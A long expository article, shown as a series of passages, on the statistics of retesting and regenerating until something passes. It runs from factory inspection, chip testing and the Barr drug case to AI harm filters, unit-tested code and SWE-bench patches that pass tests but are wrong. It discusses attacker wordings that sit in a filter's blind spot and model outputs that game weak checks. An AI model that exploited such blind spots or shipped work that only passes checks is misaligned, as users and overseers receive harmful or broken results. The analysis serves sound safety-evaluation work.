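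Suppose errors on repeated tests of the same item are independent. If a factory retests rejects, up to n tests in all, and ships an item as soon as it passes once, a bad item is stopped only if all n tests catch it, so the miss rate rises from m to 1 − (1 − m)^n. If the factory instead requires n passes, a bad item ships only if all n tests miss it, so the miss rate falls to m^n. The share of good items that pass also rises under the first policy, from g to 1 − (1 − g)^n, and falls under the second, to g^n.

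The next table uses the filter from the 1,000-request example, with m = 5% and g = 80%, and an input that is 40% harmful.

| Policy | Miss rate | Harmless outputs passed | Harmful share of releases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One test | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Up to three tests, one pass is enough | 14% | 99% | 8.7% |
| Three tests, all must be passed | 0.0125% | 51% | 0.016% |

Retesting rejected outputs lets almost all the harmless ones through but more than doubles the harmful share of what the system releases. Requiring three passes means harmful outputs very rarely get through, but it rejects nearly half of the harmless ones.

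For this filter, redrawing is better than retesting rejects. Testing the same output up to three times yields 595 harmless answers and 57 harmful ones per 1,000 requests, while drawing up to three outputs yields 840 and 35. Redrawing does better because 76% of the outputs rejected by the first test are harmful, compared with 40% of new draws. The advantage shrinks as h approaches 1, because a new draw is then almost certain to be harmful too.

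Retesting rejected items raises the overall miss rate less if the second test is more accurate. If the first test has miss rate m₁ and the second has miss rate m₂, the overall miss rate is m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂, which is just under 6% for m₁ = 5% and m₂ = 1%. Anthropic's two-stage classifier has this design.

A loop that redraws can also require each output to pass several checks. With n checks, the loop's formula is the same except that m^n replaces m and g^n replaces g. On a high-harm request from the invented pool, requiring two independent passes lowers the harmful share of released outputs from 91% to 51%, and requiring three lowers it to about 10%. Extra checks can therefore help a great deal even on the worst requests, but only if their errors are independent.

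Repeated inspection also costs money, and Duffuaa and Khan calculated when it pays. They modeled parts for machines such as aircraft and space shuttles, where accepting a bad part costs far more than scrapping a good one. Inspectors checked three characteristics of each of 100 components and could repeat the whole inspection on the components they accepted. When inspectors passed 1% of the characteristics that should have been scrapped, one round was cheapest, and 0.6% of accepted components were defective. When they passed 3%, two rounds were cheapest, and only 0.04% were defective. The less accurate inspectors accepted a smaller share of defective components because the cheapest plan had them do 403 inspections instead of 241.

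Dodge and Romig also allowed second chances, but they counted them in the plan's overall risk. In their double sampling, a lot that narrowly fails on a first sample gets a second one, and the inspector decides by the total number of defects in both. The consumer's risk is the sum of the chances of passing at each stage. In one example, a lot that is 5% defective passes on the first sample with probability 5.8% and on the second with probability 4.2%, for a total of 10%, the same as a single sample would allow. The first sample has to be more demanding to keep the total within that limit. A drug company that retests a failed batch and ignores the first result doesn't account for the added chance of passing. The designer of a loop could do so by choosing the filter's threshold to keep the escape rate within the limit over all K draws rather than over one.

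### When the tests make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption for repeated tests of one item. A list of forbidden words gives the same result on the same text every time, so the miss rate under either policy stays at m rather than becoming 1 − (1 − m)^n or m^n.

Most correlated errors fall between these extremes. For example, the average miss rate could still be 5% if 4% of harmful outputs passed every time and the filter missed each of the others about 1% of the time. Any evaluation that tested each output once would measure the same average.

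| Policy | Miss rate, independent errors | Miss rate, correlated errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| One test | 5% | 5% |
| Up to three tests, one pass is enough | 14% | 7% |
| Three tests, all must be passed | 0.0125% | 4.0% |

Correlation makes retesting rejects less harmful, because the outputs most likely to be missed have mostly passed already. It also removes nearly all the benefit of requiring several passes, making the true miss rate 320 times what an engineer would calculate by assuming independence. Whenever the miss probability varies between harmful outputs but errors on any one output are otherwise independent, 1 − (1 − m)^n is too high for retesting rejects and m^n is too low for requiring several passes. An engineer can therefore safely use the first formula as an upper limit, but not the second.

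Miss rates can also change over time. Duffuaa and Khan note that most research treats inspection errors as fixed, although they vary with the time allowed, the working environment and the inspector's fatigue. Fatigue doesn't affect a software filter, but its average miss rate can change when the mix of requests in the loop changes.

### Faults outside a chip test's reach

Chip testing has an extreme form of correlated error. A test program can detect some possible faults in a circuit and not others, and running the same program again will never reveal the others. In 1981, T. W. Williams and N. C. Brown published a formula for how many faulty chips get through. It uses the yield Y, the share of manufactured chips that have no faults, and the fault coverage T, the share of possible faults that the test can detect:

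share of passed chips that are faulty = 1 − Y^(1 − T)

*Defect Level vs. Yield and Fault Coverage* (Nakamura, Savir and Fujiwara, 2005) gives a short derivation. Suppose a chip has N possible faults, each present independently with probability q. The chip has no faults with probability Y = (1 − q)^N. If the test detects TN of the possible faults, a chip that passes has none of those but may have any of the other (1 − T)N. It has none of these either with probability (1 − q)^((1 − T)N) = Y^(1 − T), so the probability that a passing chip is defective is 1 − Y^(1 − T), which is the formula.

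When a test covers 99% of faults, the share of passing chips that are faulty depends on the yield. If half the chips are good, 0.69% of those that pass are faulty. If 90% are good, 0.11% are. At a yield of 80%, the manufacturer needs 99.955% coverage to get down to 100 faulty chips per million that pass. *On Defect Level Estimation and the Clustering Effect* (de Sousa, 2000) gives the required coverage as 99.55%, but at that coverage the formula gives about 1,000 per million.

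Under the Williams-Brown formula, too, the share of faulty chips among those that pass can approach 100%, but it rises slowly as the yield falls. At 99% coverage and a yield of 1%, 4.5% of passed chips are faulty. A filter with a fixed miss rate does much worse. At a yield of 90%, the formula implies that the test misses 0.95% of faulty chips. If that rate still held at a yield of 1%, nearly half of the passed chips would be faulty. By the formula, the miss rate instead falls to 0.05%, because chips from a bad process tend to have several faults each and the test is more likely to detect at least one.

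A language model's worst requests may not have this helpful property. If such a request produces text with many obvious signs of harm, the filter should catch more of it, and hm/s calculated with the average m would be too pessimistic. If an attacker has found a wording that produces harmful text without the signs the filter detects, m is above average for that request, and the estimate is too optimistic.

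The formula assumes that all faults are equally likely and independent, that the testing equipment works perfectly, and that every good chip passes. De Sousa adds that it fits factory data poorly when T is the usual measure of coverage, which counts only "stuck-at" faults, meaning points in the circuit fixed at 0 or 1. In the data, the share of faulty chips falls steeply as coverage first increases and then levels off, whereas the formula predicts that it falls slowly at first and then faster. Some faults are more likely than others, so a test that detects the common ones lets through fewer faulty chips than its coverage suggests. But even a test that detects every stuck-at fault can miss other kinds.

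Later models account for faults that come in clusters. In 1982, Agrawal and colleagues included the average number of faults on a faulty chip, and de Sousa reports that their formula fitted factory data well. If faulty chips have five faults on average, yield is 50% and coverage is 99%, their formula gives 0.02% as the share of passing chips that are faulty, while Williams and Brown's gives 0.69%. De Sousa deliberately exaggerated the average of five for this comparison, so the gap is probably smaller in most factories.

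De Sousa's model describes clustering with a single parameter and reduces to the Williams-Brown formula when clustering is weak. With the misprint corrected, strong clustering in his example lowers the coverage needed for 100 faulty chips per million from 99.955% to about 99.55%. But that comparison holds the average number of faults per chip constant, so clustering also raises the yield, to about 95%. If the yield stays at 80%, the coverage needed is about 99.88%, so clustering still relaxes the requirement, but by much less than the tenfold he describes.

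Nakamura and colleagues did not assume that the testing equipment works. Many chips contain their own test circuits, which come from the same manufacturing process and can be faulty too. In one example, 90% of chips are good, the test circuit takes up 5% of the chip, and coverage is 95% when that circuit works but 40% when it doesn't. Allowing for faulty test circuits raises the number of faulty chips among those that pass by 6%, from 5,254 to 5,569 per million. For a new process with a yield of 40% to 60%, they found increases of 20% to 150%, and larger ones where coverage exceeded 98%. A test circuit can also fail by rejecting every chip. Such faults can make the passed chips look better on average, but they also cause good chips to be thrown away.

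## Barr Laboratories: retesting a drug batch until it passes

Drug companies also rely on imperfect tests, and throwing away a failed batch is expensive. Some companies have retested a failed batch until one result fell within the limits, then ignored the failures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this "testing into compliance". The best-known ruling on the practice is *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (1993), from the US District Court for the District of New Jersey.

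FDA inspectors criticized Barr's testing in 1989, 1991 and 1992. In June 1992 the government sued for an injunction that would make the company suspend, recall or change many of its sixty drug products. It accused Barr of assuming without evidence that bad results were laboratory errors, of discarding them whenever retests passed, and of discarding them after testing a different part of the batch. Barr denied all three charges. It had already sued the government over what it considered ad hoc regulation.

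### What counts as a failure

The government considered a batch failed if a single result fell outside the drug's specification, the range of allowed values, and the company couldn't show that the result was invalid. Barr considered a batch failed only if further tests confirmed the first result. Judge Alfred Wolin rejected both views. He thought it extreme to reject a batch for one bad tablet in a million tested, but he also found that Barr had not investigated its bad results until recently. He called such results "out-of-specification results" rather than failures, and required an investigation after each one.

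The investigation must establish whether the cause was a laboratory error, a one-off production fault such as a missing ingredient, or a flaw in the process, such as the wrong mixing time. Before any retest, the analyst and a supervisor must review the notebook, the calculations and the instrument, and record what they find. A retest can correct a laboratory error, but if the fault lies in production, Wolin wrote, additional testing alone "cannot infuse the product with quality".

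### Retesting and resampling

A retest uses more material from the same laboratory sample, while a resample is a new sample from the batch. Wolin allowed retests if the investigation found a laboratory error or no clear cause. He left the number of retests to scientific judgment, but ruled that retesting "cannot continue ad infinitum". A company must decide beforehand when testing will stop, and must reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory then. He allowed resampling only where the US Pharmacopeia, the official book of drug standards, provides for it, or where evidence shows that the first sample was unrepresentative.

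Barr had a fixed rule for failed chemical tests. If an investigation found no cause for the failure, two more analysts retested the sample, and the company released the batch if both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the specification. If a drug had to contain 90% to 110% of the stated amount, a batch with results of 89%, 91% and 91% would have passed. Barr's own statistician, Sanford Bolton, testified that two good retests didn't justify discarding a bad result, and Wolin rejected the rule.

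He did not replace it with another number. The closest he came was a footnote in the opinion, based on the testimony of FDA inspector David Mulligan, which states that three passes out of four, or five out of six, can't overcome a failure, "but possibly 7 of 8".

The government wanted 15 batches recalled, and Wolin ordered the recall of 12. For eight of those, the original sample had failed both its first test and its retest, and Barr had released the batch because a new sample passed. One of the batches Wolin did not recall had also failed before it passed, but Barr had investigated thoroughly, found that analysts hadn't followed the test procedure, and based its decision on all the data. Wolin also stopped the distribution of 24 products until Barr completed new studies of how it made them, but he declined to shut the company down.

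### Why the stopping point matters

Suppose a bad batch has a one-in-ten chance of passing each test, independent of the other results. A company willing to test it up to ten times then has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of getting at least one pass.

Requiring every retest to pass has the opposite effect. The next table gives the chance that a batch is accepted after a first failure under different rules. It includes a borderline batch that passes half its tests and a good batch that passes 95% of them.

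| Rule after a first failure | Bad batch (passes 10%) | Borderline batch (passes 50%) | Good batch (passes 95%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any one pass in up to nine retests | 61% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Two retests, both must pass | 1% | 25% | 90% |
| Three retests, all must pass | 0.1% | 13% | 86% |
| Five retests, all must pass | 0.001% | 3% | 77% |
| Seven retests, all must pass | 0.00001% | 0.8% | 70% |

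Requiring two passing retests stops nearly all very bad batches but lets through a quarter of the borderline ones. Requiring seven stops almost all of both, but 30% of good batches that fail the first test will also be rejected on retesting. Since only 5% of good batches fail the first test, the company loses 1.5% of its good batches.

We can also calculate how many passes cancel one failure, leaving the batch no more likely to be bad than it was before testing. If good batches pass 95% of their tests and bad batches pass half, a failure is ten times as likely from a bad batch as from a good one (50% against 5%). Each pass is 1.9 times as likely from a good batch (95% against 50%), so it takes four passes to outweigh the failure. Passing three tests out of four is therefore not enough, but passing five out of six is. If bad batches pass only 10% of their tests, two passes are enough. If they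 pass 80%, nine are needed, so even seven out of eight falls short. The number of passes needed therefore depends on how close to the limit a bad batch is likely to be.

### The FDA's guidance since the ruling

In its *Guide to Inspections of Pharmaceutical Quality Control Laboratories* (1993), the FDA recommended the ruling to its inspectors as an excellent guide, but not as law or binding precedent. The agency's current advice to companies is *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (May 2022), which revises guidance from 2006. It consists mostly of recommendations, and only the regulations it cites are binding.

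A company should set the maximum number of retests in advance, in a written procedure. The number can depend on how variable the test is, but the company shouldn't change it after seeing the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the maximum number of retests, the company must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

The FDA also advises against averaging a failed result with its retests. If the limits are 90% and 110%, results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, which would pass, even though the retests tend to confirm the first, failing result. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% have the same average, but are so scattered that the test may be unreliable. Averaging is acceptable if the test method defines a single result as the average of several readings and the company did the original test that way too.

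Companies must keep all original data, even when they find a laboratory error and a retest replaces the first result. If they find no error, they have no scientific basis for replacing a failure with a pass, and should report and consider every result. They may still release the batch. In the FDA's example, a batch first tests at 89.5%, just below the limit, and then passes seven retests with results between 98.8% and 99.1%. The company might reasonably release it if a full investigation finds nothing wrong in the laboratory, the production records or the product's history. The number of passes is the same as in Mulligan's testimony, but the guidance doesn't prescribe a number of retests.

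Companies still break these rules. *Warning Letter of the Week* (Chemjobber, 2016) quotes an FDA letter to a Chinese maker of heparin, a blood thinner: "you resampled until you obtained a passing result". In July 2026, the agency criticized a Nebraska maker of veterinary drugs that had retested three bottles after a confirmed failure (*FDA Warning Letter*, 2026). Two of the three also failed, but the company averaged the results and released the batch.

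### Statistical objections

Manufacturers often set a specification so that about 95% of results from good product fall inside it. About one result in twenty then fails by chance, and *A History of the OOS Problem* (BioPharm International, 2007) argues that the logical response is to repeat the test. The article contends that the ruling, by requiring an investigation first, created extra work and tempted companies to blame the laboratory. *FDA Warning Letter Criticises Handling of OOS Results at a Contract Laboratory* provides some evidence of that temptation. It reports that in November 2025 the FDA criticized a testing laboratory that kept giving "unknown laboratory error" as the cause of bad results.

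BioPharm International also objects that the court and the FDA misunderstood averages, which are meant to estimate a central value, while the standard deviation measures the spread. The objection is fair for repeated measurements of a well-mixed sample, but the FDA is mainly concerned with companies that average only after a failure. The agency argues that if all the results are within the test's normal variability, the passing ones are no more likely to be true than the failing ones.

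The article criticizes the seven passes most harshly, calling them "completely without scientific foundation". It reports that some companies adopted seven retests as a fixed rule. The number has no derivation, but the article wrongly presents it as the judge's requirement. The opinion qualifies the number with "possibly" and rejects any inflexible retesting rule.

In *Out-of-Specification Sample-Size Confusion* (2011), the statistician Lynn Torbeck explains that the standard formula for the number of retests depends on how far the bad result was from the limit. If the limit is 95%, a result of 89% misses by 6 points and one of 94.4% by 0.6. The formula divides by the square of this distance, so the second case needs roughly a hundred times as many tests. But a company can't know the distance in advance, and the FDA doesn't want it to adjust the number of retests afterwards. Torbeck concluded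 that seven out of eight "may be as good as any".

A company can avoid part of this problem by fixing the number of retests and then using a statistical method to decide how to treat the failure. *Calculating the Reportable Result from Retest Data* (Burgess, 2013) gives an example with a limit of 95%, a first result of 94.7% and six retests between 96.1% and 98.0%. The average of all seven results is 96.6%, and its 95% confidence interval is entirely above the limit, so the company may leave the failure out of the reported value but must keep it on record. If the first result had been 92.7%, the interval would have extended below the limit and the failure would have stood. Burgess prefers a second method, which keeps the failure in the calculation but limits the influence of extreme values.

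These critics agree with the FDA that a failure should not be ignored, but they disagree about how to weigh it. BioPharm International itself calls testing until a pass fallacious, because a retest of the same sample is no more valid than the original test.

### From drug batches to AI outputs

Retesting a drug batch is like rechecking the same AI output rather than generating a new one. A bad batch stays bad however many times a lab tests it, so if it passes, the test was wrong. A regenerated output that passes may be harmless, unless every output the model produces for the request is harmful. In that case, a filter that misses 10% of harmful outputs will pass at least one of ten 65% of the time, just as a test with the same miss rate would pass a bad batch at least once in ten tries.

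Drug tests also differ from output filters in that a laboratory grinds up a few tablets to judge the rest of the batch, which patients will take untested, while a filter checks the output that the user will receive. A failed drug test is therefore direct evidence against the tablets on sale, but a rejected output is never released, and the next one gets its own check.

A rejected output still matters after a later one passes, because both come from the same model and the same request. The closest parallel in the Barr case is a test of whether all the tablets in a batch contain the right dose. In a batch of aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets had only 65% of the stated codeine. Barr tested fifty more, all of which passed, and released the batch. The court ordered a recall, partly because the product had a history of uneven doses. The fifty passes didn't show that the first result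 was wrong, since tablets in the same batch can differ. In the same way, a harmful output shows that the model can respond harmfully to that request, even if the next output is harmless.

A rejection is weaker evidence because it may be a false alarm, but it can still be informative. In the invented pool, one rejection raised the chance that a request was high-harm from 2% to 47%. An operator could respond by demanding several passes, as Mulligan's testimony suggests. If the system drew three new outputs after a first rejection and released one only if all three passed, 100,000 requests would yield about 1,920 more harmless answers and 2 more escapes. An ordinary second draw would yield about 2,020 more harmless answers and 177 more escapes. The stricter rule therefore prevents almost all of the extra escapes and loses about 5% of the extra harmless answers.

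This works so well because ordinary and high-harm requests in the pool have very different pass rates. It would do little about a request in a blind spot with a miss rate of 80%, because most harmful outputs would pass on the first draw. Even after a rejection, the next three harmful outputs would all pass about half the time.

An operator can use rejections as evidence only if it records them. Wolin required Barr to include unexplained bad results when it used past batches to show that its manufacturing process was reliable. In the pool, the filter rejects the first output for 3.8% of requests, but with no cap on regeneration every request eventually gets an output that passes, so a log of released outputs alone would contain no rejections. The record also needs to link repeated requests, because otherwise a user who resends a refused request gets a fresh set of draws.

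## Programs accepted by unit tests

Unit tests sample a program's behavior much as a drug laboratory samples a batch, so a program that passes can still fail on untested inputs. But programs are easier to study than drugs or chatbot answers, because researchers can run a second, much larger set of tests with little effort to see which passing programs really work. Stroebl and colleagues used this method in 2024 to measure what can be achieved by regenerating programs until one passes the unit tests.

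### The ceiling on unlimited redraws

Their filter was the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. A program counted as correct only if it also passed the many additional tests in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For each model, the researchers had at least 200 programs per HumanEval task (1,000 for the weak model Command Light) and 50 per MBPP task, sampled at temperature 0.8. They dropped 71 tasks on which the extended tests seemed faulty or contradicted the original ones, leaving 150 from HumanEval and 321 from MBPP.

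One HumanEval exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program written by the model CodeGen-6B found them but also cut off their decimals, so that 2.5 would become 2. The program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

With unlimited redraws, a loop eventually releases a passing program for every task on which the model can produce one. Its accuracy is then the share of passing programs that are correct, averaged over those tasks. This ceiling was lower for weaker models on both HumanEval and MBPP. In many cases it was below the accuracy of a single unfiltered program from GPT-4o, so no number of redraws would let the weaker model match GPT-4o. Most of the gap came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the HumanEval tasks and 128 of the MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

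The ceiling is least certain for the weakest models. Command Light produced no passing program in 1,000 attempts on a substantial share of HumanEval tasks, so we don't know what fraction of its passing programs would be correct on those tasks.

The share of wrong programs among those that passed also rose with the number of attempts. As in the invented pool, this happened because tasks varied in difficulty. For a given model, most tasks were either easy or very hard, and the hard ones were retried the most. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and much gentler for the Code Llama and Command models, a difference that Stroebl and colleagues could not explain. Wrong programs that passed were also worse written than correct ones, more often ignoring instructions about naming, line length and comments.

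### When another draw costs more than it is worth

A wrong program that passes the tests can do more harm than a correct one does good, because its bug may end up in software people rely on. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each loop 1 point for releasing a correct program, nothing for releasing none, and a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for releasing a wrong one. They tried caps of up to 200 draws on HumanEval with four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, averaging over 1,000 random orderings of the same programs. With a penalty of 4, the best cap was at most five draws for all four models, even though the scoring deducted nothing for extra draws. With a high enough penalty, the best cap was zero, so it was better not to use the model at all.

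A simple rule explains these results. Suppose a wrong program does c times as much harm as a correct one does good. Another attempt is then worthwhile only if it is more than c times as likely to release a correct program as a wrong one, which means that wrong programs must make up less than 1/(1 + c) of those that pass at that attempt. If this share rises with each attempt, the best cap on attempts is the last one at which the share is still below 1/(1 + c).

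The rule gives these caps for the model of easy and hard tasks based on Llama 3.1 8B, where the wrong share rises from 16% to 42%, 58% and eventually 63%.

| Cost of a wrong program (a correct one earns 1) | Highest acceptable wrong share | Best cap |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 67% | No cap |
| 0.7 | 59% | 3 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 33% | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 1 |
| 8 | 11% | 0 |

In the invented pool of requests, a cap of two draws is best if the harm from an escape is between about 0.4 and 11 times the value of a harmless answer. If the harm is more than about 460 times that value, even the first draw does more harm than good.

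The rule assigns no penalty to a refusal. If refusals drive users away, more draws are worthwhile. Choosing c is harder than applying the rule, and Stroebl and colleagues offer no evidence about what c is in any real deployment. They suggest only that c could be far above 1 where a bug creates a security hole.

### An exact formula for success

The formula for the escape rate has a counterpart for correct outputs, which Iyengar derived as part of SPLIT, a method for dividing a computing budget between drawing and checking. Let a = (1 − h)g be the chance that one draw is both correct and passed. With at most K independent draws,

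chance of releasing a correct output = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^K)

As K grows, this approaches a/s, the share of passing outputs that are correct. For one task, a/s is the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues measured.

Iyengar's proof starts from a system that makes all K draws first and then releases one of the passing outputs at random. Each output is given a random arrival time between 0 and 1, so choosing at random among the passing outputs is the same as taking the first to arrive. An output that arrives at time u is both correct and released if it is correct and passes, which has probability a, and if no other passing output arrives earlier. Each of the other K − 1 outputs has probability su of passing and arriving earlier. The chance of success is therefore K times the integral of a(1 − su)^(K−1) over u from 0 to 1, which equals the formula above. A loop that stops at its first pass has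 the same chance of success, because the order of independent draws makes no difference.

The argument extends to several models. If model i contributes nᵢ draws, with its own aᵢ and sᵢ, the chance of success is

∫₀¹ Σᵢ nᵢaᵢ(1 − sᵢu)^(nᵢ−1) ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − sⱼu)^(nⱼ) du

As with the escape rate, averaging over tasks before applying either formula can give a badly wrong result. On a set of 128 mathematics problems, 27% of Llama 3 8B's attempts are correct. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be correct 96% of the time. The true figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

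When Iyengar estimated the spread of difficulty and miss rates from small labeled samples, the formula predicted success under real unit tests fairly well. Its average error was 1.7 percentage points on HumanEval and 2.1 points on CodeContests, a collection of competition problems where it was tested for up to 8,192 draws. A simple power-law curve fitted to the same samples had errors of 2.1 and 2.8 points, respectively.

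Under the formula's assumptions, drawing more outputs doesn't change the probability that a passing output is correct, so the system can stop at the first pass without reducing its chance of success. In simulations based on CodeContests, stopping there saved between 5% and 25% of the budget with almost the same success rate. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

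### Why better models have higher miss rates

Stroebl and colleagues concluded that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates. Iyengar reports the opposite, that the rate rises with a model's ability, though he thought he was confirming their finding. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the false positive rate went from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and the ranking by false positive rate almost matched the ranking by accuracy (a correlation of 0.97).

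The two statements are compatible because they use shares of different totals. Stroebl and colleagues compare models by the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, which is the miss rate m. The invented numbers below show how one share can rise while the other falls. They assume 1,000 draws from each of two models, and tests that pass every correct program.

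| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct programs | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 45 | 31 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 31% | 3% |

The stronger model's mistakes pass six times as often as the weaker model's, but it makes so few of them that its passing programs are far more likely to be correct. If every task were like this, the weaker model would be right 69% of the time with unlimited redraws, while the stronger model would be right 90% of the time with one draw and no filter.

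A likely reason for the higher miss rate is that a weak model's wrong programs often fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's wrong programs fail only on unusual inputs that a short list of tests leaves out. An operator who replaces a model should therefore measure the miss rate again. Applying Vicuna's 1.5% miss rate to the stronger model in the table would predict that 0.17% of its passing programs are wrong, about a twentieth of the true share.

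Iyengar reanalyzed programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released for HumanEval and MBPP, so his results on those benchmarks are not independent confirmation. On MBPP, the correlation was 0.95 over ten models. He ran 80,403 programs himself on CodeContests and found the same ordering, but for only three models. The pattern may also hold only for tests with a fixed standard. When reward models scored the answers, wrong answers from stronger models passed a fixed threshold more often. This difference disappeared when he reset the threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

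### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

HumanEval tasks are small, but coding agents now change large existing programs. Long before language models could help, software engineers tried to automate program repair with tools that proposed one change after another until a program passed its tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Long and Rinard analysed two such tools and found that wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting the tools consider more kinds of change reduced the number of correct repairs they found, because they often came upon a wrong patch that passed first and stopped. In another early experiment, on the PHP language, the software being repaired helped to run its own tests.

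The usual test for today's agents is SWE-bench. An agent receives a software project and a problem report, and writes a patch without seeing the tests that will grade it, which come from the developers' own fix. According to *UTBoost* (2025), 93 engineers checked tasks by hand to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a more reliable version. *UTBoost*, which uses a language model to write extra tests, still found that 26 of the 500 had insufficient tests.

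SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed, so it accepts some wrong patches that the developers' other existing tests would catch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' tests on patches from three tools and found that 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark were wrong, mostly because they broke something that had worked before.

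Adding tests written to expose mistakes catches more wrong programs. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) first had a language model write tests for code around each fix if the original tests never ran that code. They then had a model invent wrong patches that passed all the existing tests, and wrote further tests to reject those patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

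In one task from this set, a program had to hand a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so twenty-five patches passed that would have failed on a password stored as a number. Regenerating patches until one passed the original test would not have helped, because both these patches and correct ones pass it.

The share was higher still in SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training agents. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, collected 1,854 different passing patches from a small model and counted 26.1% as wrong. A patch counted as wrong only if two language models judged it wrong and a script showed that it changed behavior that was the same in the original program and the developers' fix. This rule misses patches that are only incomplete, and another 37.3% of the patches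 remained undecided. When two of the researchers checked 15 patches counted as wrong, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12. The 26.1% figure may therefore be somewhat too high, but the true share could be much higher if many of the undecided patches are wrong.

Zhang and colleagues' results also complicate the explanation by task difficulty. The model attempted each task eight times, and between 19% and 36% of the passing patches were wrong, whether one attempt passed or all eight did. On tasks where all eight passed, the tests had missed every wrong patch. If the tests had the same miss rate on every task, almost all the wrong patches that passed would have come from tasks the model rarely passed. On some tasks, then, the tests don't catch wrong patches, so a loop releases them at the first draw and a cap on redraws cannot prevent it.

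Developers often train models on outputs that have passed a filter, so wrong programs that pass can also spoil training data, as Stroebl and colleagues warned in 2024. Zhang and colleagues checked this by adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches, and found no detectable change in the trained model's scores on new tasks. Training on tasks whose tests don't reject correct fixes did raise scores, by 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points on two benchmarks.

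### Tests that reject correct programs

Stroebl and colleagues studied tests that pass every correct program, but tests taken from real projects often reject correct ones. Of the 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks that Zhang and colleagues examined in detail, 55% had a test that would reject a correct fix, for instance by requiring the exact wording of an error message that the problem report never mentioned. In the sample they used for training, 74% of the tasks that the model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. On one task, adding one sentence to the problem report raised the number of passing attempts from zero to seven out of eight.

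On such a task, redrawing can go on for a long time without releasing a patch, because g is close to zero. The only patches that can pass are incorrect ones that the tests fail to catch and correct ones that happen to match the unstated detail.

OpenAI attributes the problem to developers writing tests to check one particular change, not every acceptable solution. Stricter tests can make it worse. If a patch fails a new test, the patch may be wrong, or the test may require something nobody asked for. Yu and colleagues used a language model to find and loosen such requirements, but some of the patches they rejected may still be acceptable.

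### Patches that maintainers would refuse

A patch can work correctly and still be unfit for use. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches as they would in their normal work. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They reviewed 265 patches that had passed the tests, written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged.

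The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR divided every score by that rate. On this scale, about half of the models' passing patches would not be merged. The maintainers rejected some patches for bugs or for breaking other code, but others for poor style, so the result is not comparable to the 20% of patches that Yu and colleagues found to be wrong. Unlike human contributors, the agents also could not respond to comments, and METR warns that newer models might do better.

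Some benchmarks now use the maintainers' standard. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one in which a solution passes only if it has no fault that would make a maintainer reject it. The company reports 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench.

Maintainers miss faults too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 patches that coding agents had written to speed up programs and that maintainers had merged. Nine gave no significant speedup or made the program slower. Nearly half changed the program's behavior on inputs that its tests didn't cover. In a loop, m is lower with human reviewers as the filter than with tests alone, but it isn't zero.

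### Proof checkers

A proof checker without bugs has a miss rate m of zero. The escape rate hm/s is then also zero for any h strictly between zero and one, however rarely the model finds a proof, so the only downside of redrawing is the computing time it takes.

This guarantee covers the theorem as written in the checker's language, which may differ from the intended theorem. A missing condition or a misplaced symbol can make a hard problem trivial. The risk is greater if the loop redraws the statement along with the proof. Suppose 5% of a model's formal statements are accidentally trivial and it always proves those, while it proves the intended theorem in 1% of its other attempts. Then 84% of the proofs that pass are valid proofs of the wrong theorem. A person can avoid this by checking the statement once, before the loop starts, and letting the system redraw only the proof.

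### When a perfect guard can exist

Proof checkers can reject correct proofs, so even they are not perfect filters. A perfect filter would block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one (m = 0 and g = 1). In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that can produce any finite text, and define a policy as the set of forbidden texts. They prove that a perfect filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether a given text is forbidden.

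An algorithm that decides the policy is itself a perfect guard. Conversely, suppose we have a perfect guard and want to check some text. The model can produce every text, so a search through all prompts and all random choices will eventually find a combination that produces this one. The guard's verdict on it is correct by assumption, so the search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy.

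Every guard for an undecidable policy misclassifies infinitely many texts. If it misclassified only finitely many, a list of corrections would make it perfect, and the policy would be decidable. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

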